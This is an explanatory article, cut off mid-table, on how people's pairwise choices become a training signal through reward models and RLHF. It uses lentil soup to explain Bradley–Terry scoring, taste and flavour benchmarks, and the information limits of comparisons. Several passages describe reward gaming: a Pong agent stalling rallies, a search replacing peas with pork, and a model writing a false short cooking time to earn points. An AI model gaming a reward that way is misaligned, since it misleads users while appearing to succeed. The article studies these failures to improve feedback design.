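# Feedback on AI outputs with many valid answers, and the limits of choosing between two

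## Background: how human choices become a training signal

Feedback on AI outputs is any judgement a person makes of something an AI system has produced, such as a thumbs up, a score out of seven, a written complaint or a choice between two versions. Developers use these judgements to adjust a system so that people like its later outputs better, and to rank systems against each other. When a task has a single right answer, a program can often do the judging. For open-ended tasks like writing a recipe, a story or a tune, which have no single right answer, the usual method is pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two outputs for the same request and says which is better.

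Thousands of recipes would be good answers to a request for a weeknight lentil soup. Red lentils fall apart quickly and thicken the soup, while green ones hold their shape and take longer to cook. Tastes also differ, so one cook may want cumin and lemon and another bacon. Since there is no list of correct answers, a developer who wants an AI system to get better at this request has to find out from people what makes one recipe better than another.

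### From imitating text to earning a reward

Developers first train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and its rivals, to predict the next word in enormous amounts of existing text. During this stage, called pre-training, they adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", where "right", "around" and "back" would all fit. Because several continuations are plausible, the model picks among them partly at random, so the same question can bring different answers. This is useful for collecting feedback, since someone can request a soup recipe four times and get four versions to compare.

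A model trained only to imitate internet text is an unreliable assistant, because text that begins with a request for a soup recipe may continue with a recipe or with a blogger's memories of Provence. Developers therefore add a second phase, called post-training. This usually starts with training the model to imitate good answers to requests. Further training then tries to maximize a reward, which is a number assigned to each output.

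For some tasks a program can supply that number, for example by running tests on code or checking a sum. Even creative requests can have a checkable part. In *Preference Data*, the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert uses the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letter, but not whether the poem is any good. In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer.

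Writing a formula for the remaining part is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captured the goal would often produce behaviour that scored well without giving the person what they wanted. With the soup, a program could confirm that the recipe contains lentils and that the stated times add up to less than 45 minutes, but not that the soup tastes good.

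Requests with many valid answers are a large part of what people ask AI models for. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) sorted customers' requests to OpenAI's models and found that about 57% were for open-ended generation or brainstorming. Classification and question answering, the tasks that automatic scoring suits best, made up about 18%.

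### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number as a reward, and shifts towards actions that earned higher numbers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the number comes from a second model trained on people's judgements. Christiano and colleagues showed that RLHF could work on simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied it to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and Ouyang and colleagues used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

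The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the first stage of training, in which the model learned to imitate them.

1. **Sample outputs.** The developer takes a request, say the lentil soup, and has the model answer it several times.
2. **Ask for a choice.** In the plainest version a person sees two recipes and picks one. Ouyang and colleagues showed between four and nine outputs at once and asked for a ranking, which they then split into pairs. A ranking of four yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the contractor reads the request once and the developer gets many comparisons.
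3. **Fit a reward model.** This is a model that learns from the human judgements to predict the reward of a new output. The usual construction takes a language model, removes the final layer that chooses words, and puts in its place a layer that produces a single number. Training adjusts the model until the outputs people chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they passed over.
4. **Train against the reward model.** The language model writes new recipes, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No person looks at these recipes.

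The third step exists because people are slow. For the task of continuing a story in a given style, Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 human choices, while the training that followed ran through two million outputs. A reward model stretches the small number over the large one. It also brings a danger, since it has learned only from outputs of the kind that people compared, and its scores may mean little for anything very different. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the language model's habits drift from where they started. In the notation of Ziegler and colleagues, training maximises

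R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ),

where x is the request, y the output and r the reward model's score. ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives to that output, π(y|x) is the probability under the model in training, and β sets how heavily the drift counts.

Another precaution is to repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's outputs. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their feedback at the start, the system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. Ziegler and colleagues found that for summaries of online posts, labellers preferred the model trained with continuing feedback 71% of the time. For the simpler style tasks, continuing feedback made no real difference.

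The method worked well enough to become standard. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the models had learned the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Two contractors comparing the same pair of answers agreed about 73% of the time.

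*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train a language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. The method still requires someone to choose between two outputs, and it uses the same formula to interpret the choice.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

That formula comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. It supposes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person choosing output A over output B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

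P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If recipes A and B have the same score, the probability that a reader picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(0)), or 0.50. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), about 0.73. A gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Each further point adds less, because the probability can approach 1 but never reach it.

Developers use the formula in reverse, to work out scores from choices. If 73 readers in 100 choose A, the formula puts A about one point above B. A reward model is usually trained on thousands of different pairs, most of them judged only once or a few times, and training adjusts the scores to make the whole collection of choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice. This penalty is 0.13 if the reward model scored the chosen recipe 2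 points above the other, but 2.13 if it scored the chosen recipe 2 points below, and training then pushes the scores the other way.

Scores on this scale have no fixed zero. Adding 100 to every recipe's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 2*, so a soup's score of 3.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another soup's score. Lambert also calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Under the formula, mistakes should vanish as the gap between two outputs widens, but real people get distracted and click the wrong button at any gap. Christiano and colleagues adjusted for this in early work by assuming a 10% chance that a response was random.

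Fitting a reward model also assumes that annotators choose as the formula describes. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, showed that when this assumption holds, the reward model recovers the pattern of preferences behind the annotators' choices. When it doesn't, the resulting system can be badly tuned. The researchers expect trouble, for example, when annotators have different viewpoints, as people who like lentil soup do.

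### Why early researchers chose comparisons over ratings

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons mainly because they found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores", even though a rating from one to ten could serve as the reward without any formula. For example, it is fairly easy to see which of two attempts at a backflip is closer to success, but hardly anyone could say whether a half-finished one deserves a 4 or a 6. Their contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or a game, each a second or two long, and could pick one, call them equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 such answers, which the researchers themselves gave in under an hour.

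There was also a technical reason to use comparisons. In the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores, because the true reward varied so much in size that a model had trouble predicting it. Neither method had a consistent advantage in the Atari games. In these tests, a program that knew the true reward replaced the human, so the results show how well an algorithm can learn from each kind of answer, but not how well people can give those answers.

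In a footnote, Ziegler and colleagues reported a similar experience with text. People in their early experiments struggled to make consistent fine-grained distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and trials on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were "almost as useful". They decided to have people choose the best of four options, to spread the effort of reading the request over more options.

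The evidence behind this nine-year-old convention is rather slight. It consists of two teams' impressions of what their labellers found easy, and some simulations. Choosing comparisons was sensible in 2017. Whether they beat ratings for recipes or stories is a separate empirical question, and later researchers have gathered better evidence on it.

### Where people meet these comparisons today

Comparisons now appear in three main settings, of which paid annotation is the least visible. AI developers hire firms to recruit and manage the people who compare outputs, and the developer and firm agree on long written instructions. Lambert says that a small contract costs around $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and that the buyer can expect to throw away a good part of the early batches.

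Public rankings are the second setting. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors type in a request, see unlabeled answers from two models, and vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, and the ratings are similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. In the ranking for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), two versions of Google's Gemini 4 led with 1527 and 1520 points. On the chess convention, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 7-point lead means that voters would pick the first model about 51% of the time. The gap was within the margin of error. Lambert puts the revenue of Arena's company at an annual rate of about $100 million in 2026.

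Most people will have seen comparisons in the third setting, inside a chat product. ChatGPT has at times shown two answers side by side and asked "Which response do you prefer?" Google does the same in AI Studio, its workspace for trying out models. According to Google's *Feedback* policy, the company records the request, all the answers shown and the user's choice. *Stupid Feature*, a complaint about these comparisons on OpenAI's user forum, describes one pair that differed only in a capital letter, and others in which both answers were wrong.

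### Reading a recipe and eating the soup

In all three settings, people normally judge what is on the screen. This works for a robot's backflip, because a clip shows what the developer wants. It mostly works for a short poem too, because people use a poem by reading it. But someone who asks for a lentil soup recipe wants dinner, and the screen shows only the instructions for making it.

A preview judgement is one that someone makes by reading or looking at an output before using it, and an outcome report is a judgement or measurement made after using it. Suppose recipe A is short, neatly laid out and lists a cooking time of fifteen minutes for green lentils, while recipe B is wordier and lists forty. Many readers would choose A. Those who cooked it would find the lentils still hard after fifteen minutes, and their outcome reports would favour B. But the reward model has already learned from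 the preview judgements to score A higher, and training will produce more recipes like it.

Ouyang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with safety. They had asked their contractors to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how the outputs would be used. The contractors also hadn't written the requests themselves, and could only guess what the customers who wrote them had in mind. Someone paid to compare two soup recipes likewise has to judge them without cooking them or knowing who will eat the soup. Christiano's contractors needed only a few seconds for each comparison, while reporting how the two recipes turned out would require cooking both, probably over two evenings.

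## Separating what can be scored automatically from what cannot

The first step in designing feedback is to split the quality of an output into parts and decide who or what could judge each one. For example, if a soup recipe is meant for a guest with a nut allergy, a program could check it for walnuts instantly, so nobody should spend an evening cooking the soup before finding them.

### Four parts of quality

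Checkable constraints are requirements that a program can test from the output alone, such as "no nuts" or "under 40 minutes". Facts of use also have a right answer, but someone has to use the output to find it, for example by cooking the soup and seeing whether it thickens. On matters of taste, people who agree on all the facts still want different things. Variety is a property of the whole set of answers, since ten recipes can each be good even if all ten are the same red lentil soup with cumin.

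| Part of quality | Lentil soup | Short story | Who or what can judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable constraints | No nuts; the stated times add up to less than 40 minutes | Under 1,000 words; mentions a lighthouse | A program |
| Facts of use | Whether the lentils soften in the stated time and the soup thickens | Whether a reader finishes it, or guesses the ending early | Someone who has cooked or read it |
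| Taste | Cumin and lemon, or bacon | Spare prose or ornate; a happy ending or a sad one | The person it is for |
| Variety | Whether ten requests bring ten different soups | Whether ten stories share a plot and a heroine's name | A comparison across the whole set |

A program can add up the times a recipe states, but how long the soup really takes is a fact of use. To check for nuts, the developer needs a proper list of ingredients, because a search for the letters "nut" would reject recipes with nutmeg or butternut squash and accept one with almonds. The facts of use are easier to learn for the story than for the soup, because a reader who reaches the end already knows most of them.

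### Taste in writing

To test whether a model can learn taste, researchers have to remove the other differences between two outputs. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Beyond Correctness* with WritingPreferenceBench, a collection of 1,800 pairs of texts in eight genres, including fiction, poetry and advertising. Two thirds of the pairs are in English and the rest in Chinese. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every request, and a program discarded the 15% or so that had serious grammatical errors, contradicted the facts or ignored the request. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training then scored responses from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The benchmark kept only pairs where at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least a point and the lengths were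 not too different.

Each model had to pick which of two texts the annotators preferred, so guessing would be right half the time. Four standard reward models averaged 52.7%, and fourteen general language models used as judges without training for the task averaged 53.9%. Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing scored 81.8%. Ying and colleagues conclude that standard reward models have mostly learned to detect errors, and that judging taste may require written reasoning.

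The 81.8% is one model's score in English. The same model got 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two models of its type got 62.5% and 56.8% in English. The three average about 65% across both languages. Written reasoning doesn't seem to explain the best model's score, because it gave the general judges no advantage. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, got 48.1% in English, while ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not reason at length, got 68.7%. The average for the standard reward models is also a little uncertain, because the results list the same English scores for two unrelated models in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

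Even so, one model's score of 81.8% is enough to refute the blanket claim that taste cannot be learned. If the annotators' preferences had no pattern, no model could have matched them four times in five over 1,200 pairs. But the right answer for each pair was the text that at least two of its three annotators preferred, so the pattern is in the majority's taste. The score shows little about whether a model could learn that one reader likes ornate prose when the others like it plain. Length may also have hinted at which text was preferred. The preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones, so the texts were less closely matched in length than it sounds.

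A second benchmark, *LitBench*, from the EACL computational linguistics conference in March 2026, suggests that a reward model's training data matters more than whether the model reasons in writing. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected stories people had posted on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where many users answer the same prompt, and used readers' upvotes as the preferences. They kept stories with at least 10 upvotes and required a clear gap in upvotes between the two stories in each pair. The winner also had to be the later post, so that it couldn't have won by having more time to collect votes. Since the longer story won in 65% of pairs, they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

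The best ready-made judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the Reddit voters 73% of the time. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the story pairs reached 78%. A model trained to name the better story directly did about as well, but when Fein and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 72%. So the standard Bradley–Terry design, which barely beat chance in WritingPreferenceBench, worked well once trained on stories. There, Ying and colleagues had tested reward models that other teams built for other purposes, including one for mathematics.

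The 78% did not carry over to machine-written stories, however. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 crowd workers to compare the story the reward model ranked best with the one it ranked worst. The workers chose the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time, although the best and worst of 64 should be the easiest pair to tell apart. This is a serious weakness because training would use the reward model to score this kind of story. Both teams tested models from 2025, and newer ones may well be better judges, but a developer would still have to check them on outputs from the system being trained rather than on Reddit posts.

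### A reward for culinary decisions

In *FLAVOURBENCH*, Chen and Hayretci (2026) tried to score cooking tasks without human or machine judges by working out the score of every possible answer in advance. They used Epicure, a system that places 1,790 ingredients in a mathematical space, based partly on recipe collections, and treats nearby ingredients as similar. In each task, the model being tested must pick three of eight ingredients, and Epicure scores all 56 possible combinations.

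The scoring depends on the task. When the model has to replace an ingredient, 80% of the raw score comes from how similar the three choices are to the original and 20% from how well they go together. For choosing accompaniments, the split is 65% to 35%. Some tasks also set a diet or a limit on processed food, and a choice that breaks the limit gets zero. A formula then stretches the raw scores u within each task onto a scale from 0 to 100:

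s(a) = 100 × (u(a) − u_min) / (u_max − u_min)

If the worst choice has a raw score of 0.30 and the best 0.70, a choice with 0.60 earns 75 points. When asked to replace Boursin cheese, one model picked fromage blanc, quail egg and goose egg, a combination that earned 15 points.

Twenty-seven models answered the same 534 FlavourBench tasks. Grok 4.6 came first with 65.1 points, 0.1 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Command R+ came last with 47.9. Random choices would average about 31. The difference in score was statistically significant for only 101 of the 351 pairs of models, so the benchmark can separate strong models from weak ones but can't identify the best one.

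Chen and Hayretci also tested whether a model can learn from these scores. They trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the best answers to 270 tasks. They trained a second copy on the same answers paired with the wrong questions, which taught it the answer format but nothing about food. On 84 tasks built around new ingredients, the first copy scored 44.2 and the second 30.9. The gap of 13.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 20.3) shows that the scores work as a training signal.

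It is less clear whether the score is a signal about good food. In its favour, Chen and Hayretci took ingredient swaps that home cooks had mentioned in recipe comments and looked up where Epicure placed them. On average, the cooks' substitute ranked above about 80% of the ingredients in its food group, compared with 50% by chance. But they checked this on the public versions of Epicure, while the benchmark's scores come from another version whose training history they could not recover. When they rescored everything with the public versions, the order of the models hardly changed, but the best answer stayed the same in only 28% to 38% of tasks. This does little harm to a ranking, because errors average out over hundreds of tasks. It matters more in training, where the model learns the best answers themselves, most of which would be different under another version of Epicure.

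The map also leaves out most of what goes into making a meal. For the lentil soup, it could favour cumin, lemon and carrot over five other ingredients, but it doesn't cover how much cumin to use, when to add the lemon or how long to simmer the lentils. Nobody cooked or tasted anything. Because the best of the 56 choices always gets 100 points, three mediocre ingredients can earn full marks if the other five are worse.

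### Whether machines can measure flavour

In *The bottleneck to AI solving lab-grown meat will be taste*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a machine learning researcher in food science argues that instruments cannot replace human tasters. The standard texture machine squeezes a sample twice and turns the resistance into figures for qualities such as hardness, springiness and chewiness. The researcher found that, of these, only hardness corresponds to anything an ordinary eater would notice. Measured viscosity does track how thick a liquid seems, the sound of breaking tracks the crispness of dry foods, and a pH meter roughly tracks sourness. Hundreds of other qualities have no instrument to measure them.

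The essay also gives two reasons to expect this to last. Ingredients affect each other's taste, so fish sauce tastes different in beer than in a Thai curry. Expectations also change perception, and people love or hate the same smell depending on whether it is labeled parmesan or vomit. The researcher advises giving people the food and asking them.

In published work on texture, instrument measurements mostly agree with people's judgments of hardness. In *The mechanical and sensory signature of plant-based and animal meat*, people's rankings of eight products by hardness closely matched the measured stiffness. *Texture profile analysis and rheology of plant-based and animal meat* compared 16 tasters' ratings with results from the double-squeeze test and found that hardness generally matched. But the tasters could not tell the products apart by how springy, gummy or sticky they were. The words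 may have been unclear to them, in which case there was no stable perception for an instrument to match.

Prediction from chemistry works better, at least for single molecules. Zimmermann, Sieben and colleagues (2025), in *A chemical language model for molecular taste prediction*, classified molecules as sweet, bitter, sour or umami with over 91% accuracy. Smell is harder to predict, and *Artificial Intelligence for Food Innovation* (2025) reports that one model's predictions for new odour molecules reached correlations of about 0.6 with a trained panel in representative cases. Gunning and Tagkopoulos (2025), in *A systematic review of data and models for predicting food flavor*, partly attribute this difficulty to the lack of an agreed measure of odour. They also found little data on texture and only two datasets suited to predicting taste intensity, both for sweetness.

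*Predicting food taste with bound-driven optimization* (Tagkopoulos, Sfondilis and colleagues, 2026) calculated the taste of 70 foods from the tastes and proportions of their ingredients, with an upper and a lower limit for each taste. Trained tasters' scores were above the upper limit in 77% of cases, and in 97% for saltiness. Boiling drives off water and leaves the salt behind, while browning and the breakdown of proteins create flavours that the raw ingredients lack. Ingredients change one another, as the essay says, but part of the effect is predictable. Adding a few simple corrections, such as the share of water or onions in the recipe, cut the average error from 14.7 to 7.3 points on a 100-point scale.

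Chemical measurements have helped make beer that tasters preferred, which is the strongest evidence against the essay's claim that instruments never point towards more delicious food. Schreurs, Piampongsant and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning*, measured 226 chemical properties of 250 Belgian beers and gathered 180,000 online reviews. Their model accounted for 67% of the variation in the reviewers' average ratings. They then took a blond beer and a non-alcoholic one and raised the levels of the compounds that the model associated with liking. Tasters preferred the altered versions in blind tests.

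Yet the same approach accounted for only 9% of the variation in the overall liking scores of a trained panel that tasted the 250 beers blind. One reason for the gap is that averaging thousands of online reviews removes a lot of noise. Another is that online reviewers know what they are drinking, and they rated expensive beers higher, which the panel did much less. So some of what the model predicted well was probably reputation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Generative Science of Food Formulation* (2026) notes that datasets rarely capture such effects of context and expectation properly.

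Newer studies show that a model of liking depends heavily on whose liking it has to predict. In *Volatile and Nonvolatile Contributors to Lager Beer Acceptability in High-Flavor-Liking Consumers*, Borcherding, Booth and colleagues (2026) had 134 people taste 18 lagers and found two groups of about equal size, one preferring strong flavour and the other mild. They identified 11 compounds associated with liking in the first group. When they added these to that group's least favourite lager, 67% of the drinkers tested preferred the new version, although its average score rose only from 5.5 to 5.7 on a nine-point scale. They also found four compounds that tasters could not detect in water but that made beer taste more bitter and sharp, so testing each ingredient by itself would have missed them.

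Coffee drinkers split in a similar way. In *AI-driven prediction of consumer liking of coffee from sensory data*, Gunning, Serantes Laforgue and colleagues (2026) analysed 118 people's ratings of 27 black coffees. About half tended to prefer roasted and chocolate notes, and the others fruit and flowers. No chemical or physical measurement correlated significantly with how much an individual liked a cup. Acidity became a useful predictor only after the researchers averaged everyone's ratings. A model predicted individual liking with 75% accuracy, but it used the drinkers' own answers about whether the cup was sweet and whether its acidity and strength were right, which comes close to asking whether they liked it.

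*TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, October 2026) compared models with individual tasters. The task was to say which of two plant-based foods tastes more like the animal product it imitates, and a large panel's average ratings determined the right answer. The median panel member agreed with the rest of the panel on 65.0% of pairs. The best model, which used ingredient lists, nutrition figures, photographs and chemical data, got 66.1% of the same pairs right, so it is about as good as one taster and costs almost nothing. But five tasters together reached 72.5%, and the panel's own consistency sets a rough ceiling of 82.5%. Individual tasters hardly agreed with each other, scoring 0.077 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Using a better classifier of single molecules made no reliable difference to the ranking of foods.

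The essay is right that few single measurements correspond to anything people taste, but it goes too far in treating prediction as hopeless. Models that combine hundreds of measurements can predict average liking within a narrow class of products, such as Belgian beer. Building those models required people to taste the products first, 180,000 times for the beers. Nobody has a comparable record for home-made lentil soup, and an average would not show whether a particular guest wants cumin or bacon. A developer could reasonably use such a model to pick the more promising recipes for people to cook. A later section covers how to run the tastings.

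### When the checkable part stands for the whole

Even when an automatic score is available, optimizing for it can produce bad results. Tagkopoulos and colleagues also ran their flavour model in reverse, using a search program to adjust the ingredients of a pea soup until it was less salty but otherwise close to a target taste. Predicted saltiness fell by 16%, and the predicted savoury taste was preserved. To achieve this, the program removed the added salt, cut the peas from 24% of the recipe to 2%, and added pork and oil amounting to about 42% of the total weight. The recipe scored well but is no longer pea soup, because neither the target nor the limits on ingredients required a reasonable amount of peas. Setting a minimum for peas would fix this case, but the search could still violate other requirements that nobody had specified. Tagkopoulos and colleagues recommend testing such recipes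 on a panel before producing them.

Training a language model on an automatic score is a search of the same kind. Suppose the reward for a lentil soup recipe gives a point each for containing lentils, leaving out nuts and taking less than 40 minutes. A recipe for tinned lentils warmed in water gets full marks. Once every recipe does, nothing in the reward favours a good soup over a dull one. If the developer instead gives more points for shorter times, the model can earn them most easily by writing "fifteen minutes", however long the lentils need. A rubric, which is a written list of criteria for a model to grade, covers more qualities but can leave similar gaps.

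Scores learned from data can fail in the same way. In the beer study, predicted liking levelled off as the amount of ethyl acetate rose and never fell, although too much of it smells of nail polish. Schreurs and colleagues explain that commercial beers rarely contain enough of any compound to spoil them, so the model had no examples of excess to learn from. A program searching for the highest score would not be penalised for adding too much. A score that rates each output separately also doesn't measure variety, so the same top-scoring recipe could be returned ten times and get full marks each time.

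It is safer to use the checkable part as a pass-or-fail test before people judge the rest. A soup with walnuts is useless to the guest with the allergy, and good flavour should not make up for that. FlavourBench applies this rule by giving zero to a choice that breaks the diet. Some limits are less strict. A very good soup that takes 42 minutes may be welcome, so the developer can show people the time and let them weigh it. People then judge only recipes that have already passed, and their choices provide information about use and taste. Ying and colleagues also screened out the faulty texts before any annotator scored one.

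## What a choice between two outputs tells a learner

When people choose between two recipes that have passed the automatic checks, the learner, usually a reward model, receives only the recipes and the choice. This limitation matters a lot when choosing takes two evenings of cooking, though hardly at all when it takes five seconds.

### Counting the bits

Information theory measures an answer by how much uncertainty it removes, in units called bits. If the learner expects the reader to choose recipe A with probability p, the answer carries on average

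H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This quantity is the entropy of the answer. It peaks at 1 bit when p is 0.5, so a choice between two can never carry more than that. If the learner could already predict the answer with 90% confidence, the average falls to 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is only 0.08.

When the reader has more than two possible answers to choose from, the choice gives the learner at most log₂ N bits of information, where N is the number of possible answers. Dividing this maximum by the number of outputs gives a rough measure of how much the learner gets for the reader's effort.

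| What the reader does | Outputs read | Possible answers | Most bits per answer | Most bits per output read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Picks the best of four | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ranks four | 4 | 24 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Ranks nine | 9 | 362,880 | 18.5 | 2.1 |

Picking the best of four outputs, as Ziegler and colleagues had people do, gives twice as many bits as picking the better of two, but requires reading twice as many outputs. A full ranking gives more bits because the reader also orders the outputs that didn't come first. The table also shows that the 36 pairs Ouyang and colleagues drew from a ranking of nine hold at most 18.5 bits in total. The pairs overlap because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C.

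*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) accordingly describes ranking longer lists as a way for the person to convey more information to the learner. In an expert evaluation for *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), comparing outputs in groups yielded 86.7% more preferences than comparing them in pairs. The gain in information was probably smaller, since some preferences follow from others. All the figures in the table are also upper limits, because a reader who can't tell whether the fifth soup is better than the sixth will order them at random.

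Choices between outputs supply very little data by the standards of machine learning. The 5,000 best-of-four choices that Ziegler and colleagues collected for one task come to at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, about the size of a short recipe saved as text. That was enough because the model had already learned a great deal about language, and training only had to shift its outputs in one direction. More choices were also cheap to collect. But someone who spends two evenings cooking two soups before choosing between them still gives the learner at most one bit, and everything else they noticed is lost.

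### Why a coin-flip answer has high entropy and no information

If two soup recipes differ only in that one has a teaspoon of cumin and the other has a teaspoon and a pinch, no reader can tell which is better. The learner can't predict which one a reader will choose, so the choice has one bit of entropy. But the learner learns nothing about quality from it, because readers who love cumin and readers who hate it would both choose at random.

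Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe this problem in robotics in *Asking Easy Questions*. In their example, a robot has to learn how fast to move when it reaches for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second. A popular method for choosing questions would ask the person to compare 4.9 with 5.1, because the answer would cut the range in half, even though nobody can see the difference between those speeds. Bıyık and colleagues proved that the best possible question under this method shows the person the same option twice.

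Their remedy is to subtract the person's own uncertainty from the learner's:

information gained = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the person's taste)

Suppose a learner thinks a cook is equally likely to prefer cumin or bacon. With the two near-identical cumin recipes, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If the learner instead offers a cumin soup and a bacon soup, and the cook picks the favourite 90% of the time, the first term is 1 bit but the second is only 0.47, so the gain is 0.53 bits. In simulations, robots that chose questions this way learned faster, and people found the questions easier.

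The same subtraction gives a rough estimate of how much information real preference data contains. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, each contractor must have picked the group's favourite about 84% of the time, and a choice conveyed at most 0.36 bits about what the group preferred. If some pairs were obvious and the rest were coin flips, the figure rises to 0.46 bits. Both estimates count all disagreement as noise. In the soup example, some of the disagreement would reflect differences in taste, which are useful to a learner that keeps track of who answered.

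*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) seems to recommend the opposite, because it treats near-ties as the most ambiguous pairs and therefore the most informative to ask about. The two positions are partly compatible. A reward model can give two soups similar scores simply because it has learned little about them, even though any cook would have a clear favourite. Asking about that pair is useful. Repeating a question also helps. One answer about a true tie is worthless, but if 100 answers split evenly, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the two scores within about 0.4 points of each other. That is useful to know, though a developer might not want to collect 100 answers to learn it.

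### What the answer leaves out

A choice between two outputs doesn't show how much better one is than the other, even when the person choosing is confident and well informed. A reader who finds recipe A slightly better and a reader who finds recipe B inedible both click on A. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out that the two-way format discards ties as well as answers such as "slightly better". People can supply some of this information, and a model can learn from it. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), models trained on graded answers predicted the strength of new preferences to within one grade about 85% of the time, although allowing an error of one grade is lenient on a short scale.

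*When Less Is More* (2025) shows that reducing graded answers to two-way choices can significantly improve the estimate of a ranking. A developer who only wants to rank soups may therefore lose nothing by asking just which of two is better. But the size of the difference between two outputs matters when training has to give up something on one request to gain something on another.

The answer also leaves out whether both outputs were good or both bad. People choose the better of two soups 73% of the time whether the scores are 8 and 7 or 2 and 1. Comparing each soup with others can place it higher or lower, but only if the comparisons connect the soups to one another. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) identify this connectivity and the size of the gaps between outputs as what determines how quickly a learner can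 recover the scores. If red-lentil soups are compared only with each other, and green-lentil soups likewise, no number of choices will show which group is better. Even if the comparisons connect every soup, all the soups could be bad.

Finally, the learner doesn't find out why the reader chose an output. Lambert notes that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into one number, together with the annotator's culture and the interface they used. A reader who picks the soup recipe with lemon may have wanted the lemon, or may have liked the numbered steps. The learner can separate these reasons only by seeing other pairs in which one feature changes and the other doesn't. Distinguishing eight equally likely reasons takes 3 bits, so at least three well-chosen pairs, whereas the reader could have stated the reason directly.

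### How a reliable recipe loses to a riskier one

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) proved in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can fall far short of making up for the information each one leaves out.

Zhao and colleagues use a simplified picture of post-training. In it, pre-training has already given the model a set of strategies for answering, and post-training only changes which strategy it uses for which request. The model sorts requests into a limited number of internal categories and assigns each category a strategy or a random mix of strategies. They compare this to an election in which the strategies are candidates and the requests are voters. Each request's ballot ranks the strategies by how well their outputs serve that request. The internal categories are like electoral districts, each with its own winner.

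Earlier researchers had shown that standard RLHF chooses winners by the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates. With three candidates, a voter's favourite gets two points, the next gets one and the last gets none. Zhao and colleagues construct a small election in which the Borda count elects the wrong candidate, and their example can easily be restated as a choice among soups.

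Suppose three people ask for a lentil soup recipe without saying which lentils they have. Two have red lentils and one has green. The model puts all three requests in one category and must choose a single strategy. One strategy is to recommend simmering the lentils for 15 minutes, which is perfect for red lentils but leaves green ones hard. Another is to recommend 45 minutes, which suits green lentils but burns red ones onto the pan. A third is to tell the cook to start tasting after 15 minutes and stop when the lentils are soft, which works for both but is slightly inconvenient.

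| Strategy | Red lentils, first cook | Red lentils, second cook | Green lentils | Total usefulness | Borda points |
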